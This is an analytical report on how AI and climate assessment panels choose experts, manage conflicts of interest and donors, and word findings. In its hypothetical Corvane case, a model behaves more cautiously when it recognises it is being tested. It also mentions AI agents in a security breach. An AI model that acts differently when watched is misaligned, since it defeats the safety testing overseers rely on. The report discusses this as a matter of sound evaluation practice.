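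The regional figures depend a good deal on how one counts. Half of the new authors are citizens of global south countries, eight percentage points more than the share who work there. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. By contrast, 13 authors work in Saudi Arabia, but only five are Saudi. Published figures for the sixth assessment's physical science group also differ, with one count putting the global south at 33% and another putting developing countries and economies in transition together at 42%. An AI body that announces its regional balance should say which definition it used.

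Ho-Lem and colleagues (2011) counted authors by country across the first four assessments. Australia and New Zealand had five times the global average, which Hughes attributes to long service on the Bureau, national investment and well-organised nominations. Among contributing authors, 90% came from industrialised countries. Chapter teams recruit contributing authors themselves, often from among their colleagues, so the figure gives some idea of what author lists would look like without formal rules on balance.

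Corbera and colleagues (2016) and Hughes and Paterson (2017) examined who wrote the mitigation volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment, tracing their institutions, disciplines and joint publications. Economists dominated, and a core group seemed to have planned their careers and publications around the IPCC's cycle. Corbera and colleagues also found that many authors counted as being from the global south belonged to academic networks centred in the north, so an author's nationality or employer's location is not a reliable guide to the ideas they will bring.

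Evidence from IPBES also suggests that selectors tend to achieve the kinds of balance that the rules require. Montana and Borie (2016) studied the region, gender and discipline of members of its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which selects assessment authors. Fixed regional seats guaranteed regional balance, but men and natural scientists still predominated.

Part of the imbalance comes from measures of merit such as citation counts, which favour people with research money, fluent English and access to the main journals. In a Reuters ranking of 1,000 leading climate scientists, more than three quarters worked in Europe or North America and only five in Africa. A Bureau that selected strictly on such a ranking would reproduce the geographical imbalance in research funding while believing it had been neutral. Citations carry some information about who knows a field, but they are weakest for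 finding experts on places and subjects that rich countries have not paid anyone to study, which is where an assessment most needs help.

### Influence inside author teams

Being named as an author does not guarantee influence over the text. Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) surveyed women who had taken part in the IPCC. One African author told them that she was as qualified as her colleagues, confident and fluent in English, "but I was never listened to". Other women blamed poor English or a lack of time. Each of these problems needs a different remedy from those running an assessment.

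The most detailed evidence comes from *Inside the IPCC*, for which O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues attended twelve meetings of lead authors during the sixth assessment and conducted more than 200 interviews. They describe many mundane obstacles to taking part. Authors on small budgets stayed in cheap hotels far from the venue and missed the conversations at breakfast. One African author had to fly to another city to apply for an Indian visa, and officials in Frankfurt turned her colleague back because he had no transit visa. Only one of the meetings offered on-site childcare. When the pandemic moved the work online, some authors no longer needed visas but lost their connection during discussions, and one had to keep topping up her mobile data to attend long plenaries.

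An IPCC task group on gender measured some of these problems in a survey of 1,520 contributors. Tandon summarises the 533 replies. Lack of time was the most common barrier, at 55%, followed by childcare at 33% and a lack of confidence to challenge others at 32%. Among women, 39% said colleagues had ignored them because of their gender, against 5% of men, and 40% had seen someone else take credit for their ideas, against 19% of men. Only 65% of all respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. The exact figures deserve some caution because the response rate was 35% and people with a grievance may have been keener to reply, but the gap between men and women is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

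The most serious objection to selecting for balance is that it can bring in authors who are not able to do the work, which then falls to fewer people. In a 2010 review of the IPCC by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, a coordinating lead author complained of "far too many politically correct appointments" and judged half of the chapter's lead authors not competent. A lead author from a developing country wrote that they and others in the same position had been out of their depth.

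O'Reilly and colleagues' interviews suggest that it is at best half right. Their interviewees also reported an uneven workload, but the people who did nothing included famous professors used to having junior staff do the work. Lower-status contributing authors and chapter scientists sometimes wrote more than the lead authors did. Seniority and citations did not predict effort, and one author thought that younger scientists often assessed the literature more thoroughly because they were anxious to do it well. Neither side's evidence settles how competent the appointees were, because all of it is authors' opinions of themselves and each other.

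Formal equality between chapter leaders has not solved the problem either. Each IPCC chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, and the IPCC tries to choose one from a developed country and the other from a developing country or an economy in transition. According to Hughes, all of the interviews indicate that the one from the developed country leads. Part of the reason is that governments and universities in rich countries often pay for a research assistant to compile the literature and manage references, while authors from developing countries have no equivalent. The coordinating lead authors usually also help draft the summary for policymakers, so the advantage carries over to the text that governments read.

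It is harder to say how much this changes the findings. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the views of established white men from Europe and America often ended up over-represented, but they base this on observation and interviews, not on a comparison of drafts. The best single illustration comes from the IPCC's second assessment, published in the mid-1990s. A chapter on the social costs of climate change valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing countries. The figures followed from a standard economic method, and developing countries objected so strongly that the report got stuck in the approval session. A more varied team might have foreseen the objections, though closer attention to review comments might also have prevented the dispute.

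Even a balanced team can only assess the research that exists. In The Intercept's *How Scientists From the "Global South" Are Sidelined at the IPCC*, the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that poorer countries do badly in the IPCC's scenarios for cutting emissions because only a handful of institutions, all in rich countries, can afford to build the models behind them. The article relies on critics of the IPCC and includes no reply from the modellers, so its claims about their motives should be treated with caution. But the modelling is concentrated in a few rich-country institutions, and the evidence on AI is similarly concentrated.

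The IPCC has tried several remedies. During the sixth assessment, a man complained that his chapter team lacked expertise in a subject that was a younger woman's specialty, then questioned her about who had supervised her. After she reported it, a co-chair raised the matter before nearly 200 authors, and the support unit hired trainers to run workshops at the next two meetings. Some authors from the global south found the workshops useful, but attendance was voluntary and, according to several participants, the people who most needed them stayed away. Practical help may do more than training. Some chapter leaders asked for views in writing or one to one, which helped people who would not interrupt a fast discussion in their third language.

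The UN AI Panel should take this seriously, because it did most of the work on its first report online, with members from Chile to Australia. The IPCC evidence doesn't prove that the Panel's quieter members lost influence, but the Panel could easily find out with an anonymous survey on who drafted the text, who spoke and whose objections changed it.

### Who sits on the AI bodies

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 37 nationalities among 40 people. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and every other country has one. This spread is much wider than that of any IPCC author team, mainly because the panel allows at most two members per nationality.

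The members' workplaces are less geographically diverse than their nationalities. At least ten members work for American universities or companies, but only two of them are listed as American. Two work at Princeton, one listed under Senegal and the other under Latvia. Four of the eight members from African countries work at universities in Europe or North America. These people may know a great deal about AI in their home countries, and the one from Burkina Faso co-founded an AI centre there. But a Senegalese professor at Princeton and a lecturer at Makerere University in Uganda see different things from day to day, and counting members by nationality does not capture that difference.

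Most members work at universities or public research institutes. About seven have their main job at a company, counting smaller firms as well as the big American ones. The Panel is least balanced by discipline. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, with two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. Economics is missing from that list, although one member, Leslie Teo, used to be chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. That is little economic expertise for a body that has to explain why American and Danish studies of AI and jobs disagree. The open call may have contributed to this, since it named core AI subfields at length and put the economy in a list of "related fields".

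The AI Safety Report's writers are far less international. Bengio and colleagues name 33 writers besides the chair in the 2026 edition. None has a listed affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, is listed with an Asian organisation. The 24 senior advisers are a little more varied, with two from Tsinghua University in Beijing and one each from universities in Brazil and Chile. Most of the geographical breadth comes from the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, who only comment on drafts.

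Roughly half of the writers worked at universities or academic institutes and about a dozen at think tanks or small research groups. Several of those groups exist mainly to study the dangers of advanced AI, and people who choose such work are likely to take the dangers seriously. This could make the team look one-sided, but Bengio also recruited people who would push back, including Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. Both are among the best-known critics of predictions that AI will cause a catastrophe. A chair can seek out diversity of opinion in this way, even though it is hard to write into a quota.

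Most nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel on the UK government's list of July 2025 were officials or government advisers, though Brazil, Chile, China and India sent professors, and Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony. The United States had nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce, but the 2026 report no longer lists it among the nominating countries. US federal scientists also stopped work on the IPCC's seventh assessment in 2025, and the number of authors from the US ocean and atmosphere agency fell from eight in the previous cycle to one. Even so, 55 people at American institutions will write for the assessment. Unlike a panel of government nominees, a body that recruits individual experts can keep a country's scientists after its government stops taking part.

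### One chair for two bodies

The two AI bodies are linked through Bengio's institute, Mila, as well as through his leadership of both. Five people from Mila work in the AI Safety Report's secretariat alongside the British staff, and Mila reports that several members of its community contributed to the UN AI Panel's preliminary report. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN AI Panel, was India's nominee on the AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The UN's nominee there was Amandeep Gill, whose office runs the UN AI Panel's secretariat. Counting Bengio, Ravindran and the two senior advisers who serve on both bodies, at least four of the UN's 40 experts have had a role in the AI Safety Report.

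Few people are qualified, so some overlap was inevitable. It includes critics such as Rishi Bommasani and Lucia Velasco, who have both published proposals on how such assessments should work and were among the 33 writers in 2026. The overlap also has practical benefits. Someone who has led two editions of one report can warn a new panel about approaches that didn't work, and two bodies that share members are less likely to duplicate each other's work by accident.

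Bengio has more influence over the AI Safety Report than over the UN AI Panel. The report's 2024 procedures let him settle the scope, the team and the final wording, whereas on the panel he is one of two co-chairs and his 39 colleagues can outvote him. The risk from his influence is greater in the choice of questions than in any single finding. He publicly advocates stronger precautions against advanced AI and runs LawZero, an organisation that works on safer systems. Someone with those commitments can lead a fair assessment, but when both bodies give most space to frontier risk, a sceptical government can reasonably ask whether that emphasis came from two groups of experts or from Bengio alone.

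A simple rule that nobody leads both at once would help. It would have had a drawback in 2026, when few people had comparable experience and standing. That drawback will shrink as more scientists work on these assessments, and the AI Safety Report already has two lead writers who could take on more of the chair's work. The UK government (2025) described its hosting of the secretariat as temporary, until a suitable long-term international home is found for the report. A good time to change the chair would be when that home is chosen.

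### Quotas, open calls and selection by a chair

Ko Barrett, then a vice-chair of the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that the Bureau sets no quotas for gender or nationality and puts expertise first. Without quotas, the share of women among IPCC authors rose from 8% to about a third, but this took three decades. The UN AI Panel came within one seat of an equal split between men and women in its first selection. It had no published gender quota either, only a stated aim of gender balance and a very large pool of candidates, so the comparison is better evidence for deliberate selection than for quotas.

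The UN's nationality limit is a cap, not a quota that reserves seats. A cap stops one country from dominating and leaves selectors free to choose among everyone else. Reserved seats guarantee that a region is present, but they oblige selectors to appoint somebody even when the nominations are poor. They can also harm the people they are meant to help. Tuyeni Mwampamba, an experienced author of environmental assessments, said that one is never sure whether an invitation reflects one's work or someone's diversity criteria. Caps avoid some of these problems, but they are easier to evade when they count only nationality. A cap on the country where members work would have changed the UN AI Panel's membership more than the nationality cap did.

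The best argument for an open call is the record of the national focal points. One African author of the sixth assessment never heard back from their national focal point and had to apply through an observer organisation. Under the UN's system, that person could have applied directly. But open calls reach people who are already looking. The UN's candidates had to apply in English and be able to afford three years of unpaid work, which is easier for a tenured professor than for a consultant in Dakar. Open calls also shift power from governments to whoever reads the applications. Here, that was three UN bodies with their own AI programmes, and outsiders cannot check how they chose.

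Selection by a chair is fast and makes one person clearly responsible for the result. It suits a report that has to appear every year, and it lets the chair replace a writer who does not deliver, which IPCC chapter leaders would often have liked to do. The danger is that people choose those they know. Saheb noticed that some IPCC Bureau members had published with the authors they selected, and a Bureau has dozens of members to offset one another's networks, while a single chair has only advisers. Choosing from personal networks probably explains the geography of the AI Safety Report's writers more than any lack of good candidates in India or Brazil does.

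An AI body could combine these methods by holding an open call, having a small committee from outside the secretariat draw up a shortlist with caps on how many people share a nationality or workplace, and letting the chair build a team from it. Publishing the criteria and the make-up of the pool would let outsiders see whether a gap in the team arose because nobody applied to fill it or because those who applied were not chosen. Paying members whose institutions cannot release them from other work would probably widen the pool more than any change in the form.

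### Filling ten seats

An invented example shows how such rules interact. A new AI panel has ten seats and 17 candidates, whom reviewers have scored out of 100. Candidates marked "company" work for private firms, and the two such candidates in the West work for leading AI developers.

| Region | Candidates and scores |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | Computer scientists: 97 (company), 96 (company), 95, 93. Economist: 91 |
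| Asia-Pacific | Computer scientists: 94 (company), 92. Economist: 84 |
| Africa | Computer scientists: 89 (company), 83. Public health researcher: 79 |
| Eastern Europe | Computer scientists: 88, 86 (company). Sociologist: 78 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Computer scientists: 87, 80. Lawyer: 82 |

The selectors first take the ten candidates with the highest scores. They then add three rules, one at a time. After adding each rule, they choose the group with the highest total score among those that satisfy all the rules so far.

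| Rules in force | Average score | Members from the West | Company employees | Members from outside computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 92.2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Two members from each region | 89.4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Also, at most two company employees | 88.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Also, at least four from outside computer science | 87.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The regional rule makes the panel more balanced by region but less balanced by sector. It removes three Western members, two university computer scientists and the economist, and its additions include a company employee from Eastern Europe, so half of the panel now works in industry. Selectors who checked only regional balance would miss this.

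The limit on company employees then excludes the two highest-scoring candidates. The West has good university researchers to replace them, whereas Africa and Asia-Pacific would each lose ten points by replacing their company employees. The result makes sense on the scores, but it leaves the panel with nobody who works for a leading AI developer. If the selectors think they need that inside knowledge, they have to either accept a lower-scoring member from another region or consult the developers' staff without giving them seats.

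The last rule lowers the panel's scores the least. The Western economist replaces a computer scientist who scored two points higher, and the African public health researcher replaces one who scored four points higher. The panel gains two people who can read the literature on jobs and health. Differences that small are probably within the reviewers' margin of error. If citation counts make up much of the score, some of the apparent loss from the regional rule may not be a loss of expertise either.

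One resignation could also force the selectors to change two seats. If the computer scientist from Eastern Europe withdraws, the only replacement from that region would be the panel's third company employee, so the selectors would also have to replace the company member from Africa or Asia-Pacific. A panel with several strict limits therefore needs a reserve list from the start, or a rule for which limit the selectors may relax first.

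## Handling conflicts of interest and funding

When a company employee joins a panel, someone has to decide which parts of the work that person may do. Similar questions arise about a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant, or a scientist who has spent years arguing one side of the debate about AI risk. Assessment bodies usually first distinguish conflicts of interest from bias, because the two need different remedies.

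The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council's review. The current version (IPCC, 2024) defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity, or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. A bias, by contrast, is a strongly held point of view. For example, an economist writing about wind power has at least a potential conflict if she owns shares in a wind-turbine maker, but a bias if she has argued for wind power for twenty years and earns nothing from it. The IPCC tries to remove or manage conflicts, and to offset biases by appointing people who disagree with each other.

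Reputation is hard to classify as either a conflict of interest or a bias. The IPCC's definition of a conflict covers professional interests as well as money, but the same policy later limits the word "conflict" to cases where someone could make a direct and material gain. A scientist who is famous for one theory gains from a report that endorses it, but not in a way that can be measured in money. IPBES's *Conflict of interest policy and implementation procedures* is worded a little more carefully. Under that policy, a view that brings its holder no personal gain is "not necessarily" a conflict but may be a bias.

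### From disclosure to exclusion

Every other tool depends on disclosure. The IPCC's form covers jobs, consulting, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony and board seats, and authors must also say who pays for their travel. The form doesn't cover past interests, but it does cover pending job applications. The World Health Organization (WHO) also requires experts to state how much they earned from each consultancy and how much research support they received. WHO asks for details of close relatives' jobs too. Asking for amounts helps distinguish a small speaking fee from a consultancy that pays half of someone's income.

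The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy applies to Bureau members, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the support units. It does not cover contributing authors or chapter scientists, yet O'Reilly and colleagues found that these contributors sometimes write more of a chapter than its lead authors. An AI body should require a disclosure form from anyone who drafts text, whatever their title.

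Bodies differ most in whether they publish experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency (2024), which evaluates medicines for the EU, posts all its experts' declarations and CVs online, and its committees' minutes record any restrictions placed on members. WHO has printed declarations in finished guidelines. In one, *Annex 3. Declarations of interests* lists experts by name and region, many with the entry "No interests declared". The IPCC and IPBES keep their declaration forms confidential and destroy them after five years.

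Confidentiality probably makes people more candid about their finances and families, and the IPCC says it does not want its rules to discourage participation. But confidentiality also means that only a few insiders can notice an omission. A reasonable compromise would be to publish employers, funders and approximate amounts, and keep relatives' details private.

The working group's Bureau then judges the forms of IPCC authors, but it also chose those authors and so has some reason to defend its choice. It can pass difficult cases to a conflicts committee made up of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts from the IPCC's parent organisations. IPBES collects the form at nomination and leaves the decision to a more independent committee of nine: three Bureau members, one person from each of the five UN regions, and a lawyer from the organisation that hosts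 the secretariat. At the European Medicines Agency, staff apply a published table of restrictions to each type of interest, which leaves less room for judgement and for favouritism.

If reviewers find a conflict, the expert may be able to resolve it by selling shares or by recusal, which means staying out of the discussions and decisions that the interest affects. At the European Medicines Agency, a committee chair whose institution has a grant from a company steps aside as chair while the committee discusses that company's medicines.

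The same agency excludes people more readily than the other bodies. Anyone who currently works for a pharmaceutical company, advises one on general matters or owns its shares cannot take part in the agency's work, although holdings in a diversified fund don't count. For three years after leaving a company, people face restrictions on matters concerning it and cannot chair a scientific committee. A member who intends to take a job at a company must tell the agency, which then stops that person's work immediately.

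The IPCC may keep an author who has an unresolvable conflict of interest if the author's contribution is unique and the conflict can be managed, but the committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. IPBES has no such exception.

Strict exclusion can leave a committee short of experts. When the European agency's new rules took effect in May 2025, the patients' federation EFA (2025) warned that patient representatives, who are few, could lose their place in important discussions because they had advised companies on what patients need. When experts are scarce, the agency can call on an "expert witness", who may testify in writing or in person but takes no part in the committee's discussions or conclusions.

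The remaining tool, balance within teams, works better against bias than against financial conflicts of interest. An optimist and a pessimist writing the same chapter can correct each other, but two authors paid by rival companies may both oppose a regulation that neither company wants.

| | What experts disclose | To whom | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Current jobs, consulting, research support, investments, patents, board seats | Support units for authors; secretariat for Bureau nominees | Working group Bureau for authors; conflicts committee for the Bureau | Nothing, unless an author stays despite an unresolved conflict |
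| IPBES | Significant financial, professional and other interests | Secretariat | Conflicts committee; Bureau on appeal | Normally nothing |
| World Health Organization | Jobs, consulting and research support, with amounts; relatives' jobs | WHO | WHO staff, before the work begins | Declarations in some finished guidelines |
| European Medicines Agency | Jobs, consulting, shares, patents, grants, relatives' interests | The agency | Agency staff, using fixed rules | All declarations and CVs; restrictions in minutes |
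| AI Safety Report | Contributors' "interests", with no published form | Not specified | Not specified; the chair has the final say on the writing team | Names and affiliations |
| UN AI Panel | Financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict | Not specified | Not specified | Donors' names, but no individual declarations |

The AI Safety Report has the least detailed written rules. The UK government promised in 2024 that the reports would be transparent about contributors' interests, but the procedures it published with that promise include no declaration form, reviewing committee or rule on recusal. The finished report lists contributors' affiliations but not their shareholdings or research funders.

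Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, examined English-language guidelines published since 2007 and concluded that the reporting could be better. Such a study measures whether a body follows its own rules, and a guideline that follows them fully could still be biased.

An AI body could test its rules more directly by asking members with and without company ties to rate the same evidence separately before they discuss it. A gap between the two groups' ratings would show the chair where recusal might change a finding. It would not prove that money caused the gap, since people with company ties also tend to know different things.

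### Why the usual rules fit AI badly

A medicines regulator can exclude company scientists without losing much information, because companies must submit their evidence to get approval. An AI panel does not grant approval and cannot require a developer to share unpublished tests, so if it excludes the developer's staff, it may never learn that those tests exist.

Other fields face this problem too. IAP, the InterAcademy Partnership of science academies, observed in its conflict-of-interest policy that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions may give them insights a panel needs. IAP concluded that rigid standards were impossible, but the European Medicines Agency shows that they are possible, at least where the regulator has other ways of getting the evidence.

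University researchers can have conflicts of interest too. Tony Oweke points out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that industry funds much of AI research, which favours work on commercial uses over work on social effects. Companies can also support academics with free computing time or early access to a model, which the academics may not think of as income. The IPCC's form already counts equipment, facilities and assistants as research support, so an AI body could copy that question almost unchanged.

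Recusal is also harder to apply here. A medicines committee considers one product at a time, so a member with a conflict can leave while that product is discussed. Most findings in an AI assessment concern the whole industry. A Google employee could easily avoid working on a passage about Google's own models, but a general finding that developers' safety tests are unreliable would affect Google just as much.

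### Company employees on the UN AI Panel

In June 2026, four of the UN AI Panel's members worked for large US technology firms. Oweke notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names two of the four. Joëlle Barral is a senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health, which is fairly different from building frontier models. If the European Medicines Agency's rules were adapted to AI, all four would lose their seats.

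Their presence matters most where the Panel writes about their employers. In the executive summary of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI illustrates the benefits of AI for science with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Almost any group of scientists would have picked the same example, but readers cannot tell whether Barral worked on the passage, which the Panel could have disclosed in a single line.

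The September brief raises a harder case, because it covered a security breach by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Two members' employers had roughly opposite stakes in how the brief portrayed OpenAI, because Google competes with OpenAI and Microsoft has invested heavily in it. A reasonable person could question both members' objectivity, so under the IPCC's definition each has a potential conflict of interest to declare and assess, even if neither influenced the text. The press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the Panel as 40 independent experts, but on this subject that description needed qualifying for at least two of them.

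The United Nations requires Panel members to disclose their interests, but does not say who reads the disclosures or what the reader can do about them. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on recusal or other measures where necessary. If so, the Panel has a better system than its public documents suggest, and would lose little by describing it in them.

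### Donors

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain gave the Panel money and in-kind help, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by the founder of eBay. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without this support.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, want the Panel to publish the missing amounts and conditions of its funding, along with its members' declarations, and to set up a standing conflicts committee with rules on recusal. They also propose pooling contributions so that nobody can trace a piece of work to a particular government. They find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI power depends on money from three rich countries and a fortune made in technology.

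The missing amounts are the strongest part of this criticism. If each donor gave a quarter of the money, the Panel could probably continue without any one of them, but if one donor gave most of it, members would have reason to worry about displeasing that donor, even without a threat. The objection to the donors' wealth is weaker, because poorer countries have less to give and, under its current funding, the Panel might not exist without wealthy donors.

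It is also hard to find money with no connection to the field. Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, discloses beneath it that it has received a grant from the Omidyar Network, but does not give the amount. The authors disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Neither connection discredits the article, and disclosing them lets readers take both into account.

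A more serious allegation came four days after the brief on OpenAI. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (quotation marks in the original).

How much such a tie matters depends on its details. A donor who still holds a stake in OpenAI could gain or lose from what the Panel writes about the company, whereas one who made a grant years ago would be affected much less. The acknowledgement could refer to interests that members had declared and the UN had managed, or to interests that nobody had examined. It is not evidence that a donor changed a finding, but a published register with dates and amounts would have let the Panel answer the story on the day it appeared.

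Under a draft text from negotiations over WHO policy, WHO could accept private-sector money only if the money did not pay for "normative" work, meaning the production of guidelines and recommendations. An AI panel could apply the same rule to direct contributions from companies, accepting them for translation or travel bursaries, for example, but never for drafting. The WHO text covered private-sector entities, so it might not apply to a philanthropic fund with a stake in an AI company. An AI panel's rule should therefore take into account where donors' own money is invested.

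### Advocacy, grants and reputation

Bengio's position shows how hard it can be to separate financial interests from convictions. Kahl, who writes a blog on governance, assembled the public record of Bengio's British connections. In April 2025 the UK government announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Mila's unique relationship with him as chair of the AI Safety Report. The practical case was sound, since the report needed staff who answered to its chair. Officials carried out the legally required conflicts assessment. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether they would publish it, a minister replied only that the law requires confirmation that it took place.

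The second connection is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute, which also houses the AI Safety Report's secretariat. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners, and was supporting 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, his non-profit, which received a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. He also sits on the fund's advisory board. Ministers told the Lords that the board has no part in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about members' declarations and recusals.

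Kahl stresses that he is questioning the institutions, not accusing Bengio, whose roles were public and who did not personally receive the grant. He argues that each office checks only its own decision. Procurement officials examine the contract and grant officials examine the application, but it is unclear whether anyone considers both alongside the chairmanship. The AI Safety Report's secretariat would otherwise be well placed to do so, but it belongs to the institute that runs the fund.

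LawZero, which Bengio leads, could benefit if governments become more worried about controlling AI. An assessment he chairs could therefore help LawZero by increasing that worry, even if every sentence in it is correct. His well-known opinions favour the same conclusions as this financial interest, and nobody can tell from a report which of them influenced a paragraph. Giving someone else the final say on passages about funding safety research would address the financial interest, but balancing his opinions requires colleagues with different views.

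The dispute over the OpenAI brief shows why the second remedy matters. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a company's security and oversight failure as a fault in the model, and so looked for technical solutions when existing liability law would be enough. They also object to the Panel's use of words such as "cheat" to describe what software does. The criticism is partly unfair. The Panel's press release gave neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation, and the brief discusses liability and explains that such words do not imply a humanlike mind.

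Tucker and his co-authors make a stronger point when they ask why the Panel chose this case and focused mostly on the agents' behaviour. People who study misalignment will naturally find it the interesting part, and a panel with more than one lawyer might have spent longer on who should pay for the damage.

Critics of catastrophic predictions also have reputations to protect, as do company scientists who have promised that AI will cure diseases. The IPCC's form includes questions about unpaid posts and seats on the boards of advocacy groups, but none specifically about books, open letters or public campaigns. An AI panel could ask each member for a short list of public positions on the questions it will assess. The panel would not exclude anyone because of their list, but the chair could see whether everyone assigned to a chapter had already taken the same side.

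### A researcher with an unpublished test

Suppose an AI panel writes in a draft chapter on safety testing that current tests usually detect dangerous behaviour. Nadia, who works for the fictional developer Corvane and owns shares in it, knows of an unpublished result that suggests otherwise. In 30 of 200 internal trials, Corvane's newest model recognised that it was being tested and behaved more cautiously than it did in ordinary use. The panel could use her knowledge in four ways.

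| Role | What the panel gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Her knowledge throughout the drafting | She can shape findings about her employer using data that her colleagues cannot check |
| Recused author | Her help with other subjects | She is absent when the panel discusses testing |
| Reviewer | A warning that the sentence is too confident | She may be unable to support the warning without the data |
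| Witness | Her account of the test, and answers to questions | Corvane can limit what she says |

As an author, Nadia would be barred under rules like those of the European Medicines Agency. The IPCC's exception might let her stay because her contribution is arguably unique, but her conflict of interest would be hard to manage. The result could embarrass Corvane, which gives her a reason to play it down. But if she expects rivals' models to do worse, she could also use it to help Corvane by pushing for a sweeping statement about the whole industry. Her colleagues would have to trust her in either case.

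If a panel chose an expert for her knowledge of safety tests, recusing her from the discussion of those tests would remove the conflict of interest, but also most of the reason for inviting her. She could still write usefully about another subject.

A company employee serving as a reviewer could object to a sentence without voting on its replacement. The AI Safety Report already uses company staff in this way, and its first advertisement for writers excluded them from the drafting. But a comment such as "this is too confident, for reasons I cannot share" gives the authors almost no basis for revising the sentence. The IPCC does not require reviewers to file a conflict-of-interest form, so an AI body that relied on company reviewers would need to add that requirement.

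The witness role suits this case best. Before the hearing, the panel would ask Corvane for permission to publish Nadia's statement and ask who decided which tests she could discuss. Members would then ask her how the trials worked and whether other tests had given different results. She would leave before they discussed the wording. The panel could ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test. In the meantime, it could write that tests can miss dangerous behaviour when a model recognises them, and that one developer had reported this in 15% of its trials. If Corvane refused permission, the panel could not use the figure, but it could say it had asked.

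If Nadia resigned and sold her shares, the European rules would let her become an ordinary member straight away, provided she stayed out of matters concerning Corvane for three years. At the rate of progress that the UN AI Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would double five to nine times before the restriction ended. Her knowledge of Corvane's tests would be mostly out of date by then, so an AI panel that wants it should call her as a witness while it is still current.

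## Drafting findings and recording disagreement

Once a panel has decided who may write about safety tests, its members have to agree on how strongly to word their findings. The same few studies could lead them to write "tests can miss dangerous behaviour" or "tests often miss dangerous behaviour", but a regulator who read "often" would probably trust developers' results much less. The climate and biodiversity bodies have fixed vocabularies for this, while the AI bodies mostly rely on ordinary English.

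### From studies to a sentence

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out in four pages the IPCC's method for drafting findings, which the IPCC kept for its sixth assessment. Authors draft a statement that is general enough to fit the evidence without becoming meaningless. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. The chapter has to include a "traceable account" of both ratings so that readers can check what supports the finding.

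The authors use the two ratings to choose a confidence level: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two careful teams could give different levels to the same combination. If agreement is high and the evidence robust, authors state a confidence level or a probability. If only one of these is true, they state a confidence level or a probability when they can, and otherwise report only the ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". If evidence is limited and agreement low, they report the ratings without a confidence level.

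A confidence level describes how well supported the authors find a statement, not how probable it is. Medium confidence that safety tests are unreliable means that they find the support for the statement middling, not that there is a 50% chance it is true. The IPCC did attach numbers to confidence levels in its fourth assessment, in which each of its three working groups used a different mixture of scales. It dropped the numbers for the fifth.

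Suppose the panel in the Corvane example wanted to report that models often behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. One developer's 200 trials on one model would be limited evidence. Ten papers reanalysing those trials would add little, but trials by two outside laboratories on other companies' models would add a lot, because evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good work agree. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN AI Panel leans on developers' evidence. By the same reasoning, the Panel could keep using that evidence but give it a lower rating and say why.

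If the evidence supports a probability, authors can use the likelihood scale.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so a "likely" outcome may be almost certain, and authors who know more should give a narrower range in figures. "About as likely as not" is for outcomes with roughly even odds, and authors should not use it to express ignorance. If a likelihood appears without a confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

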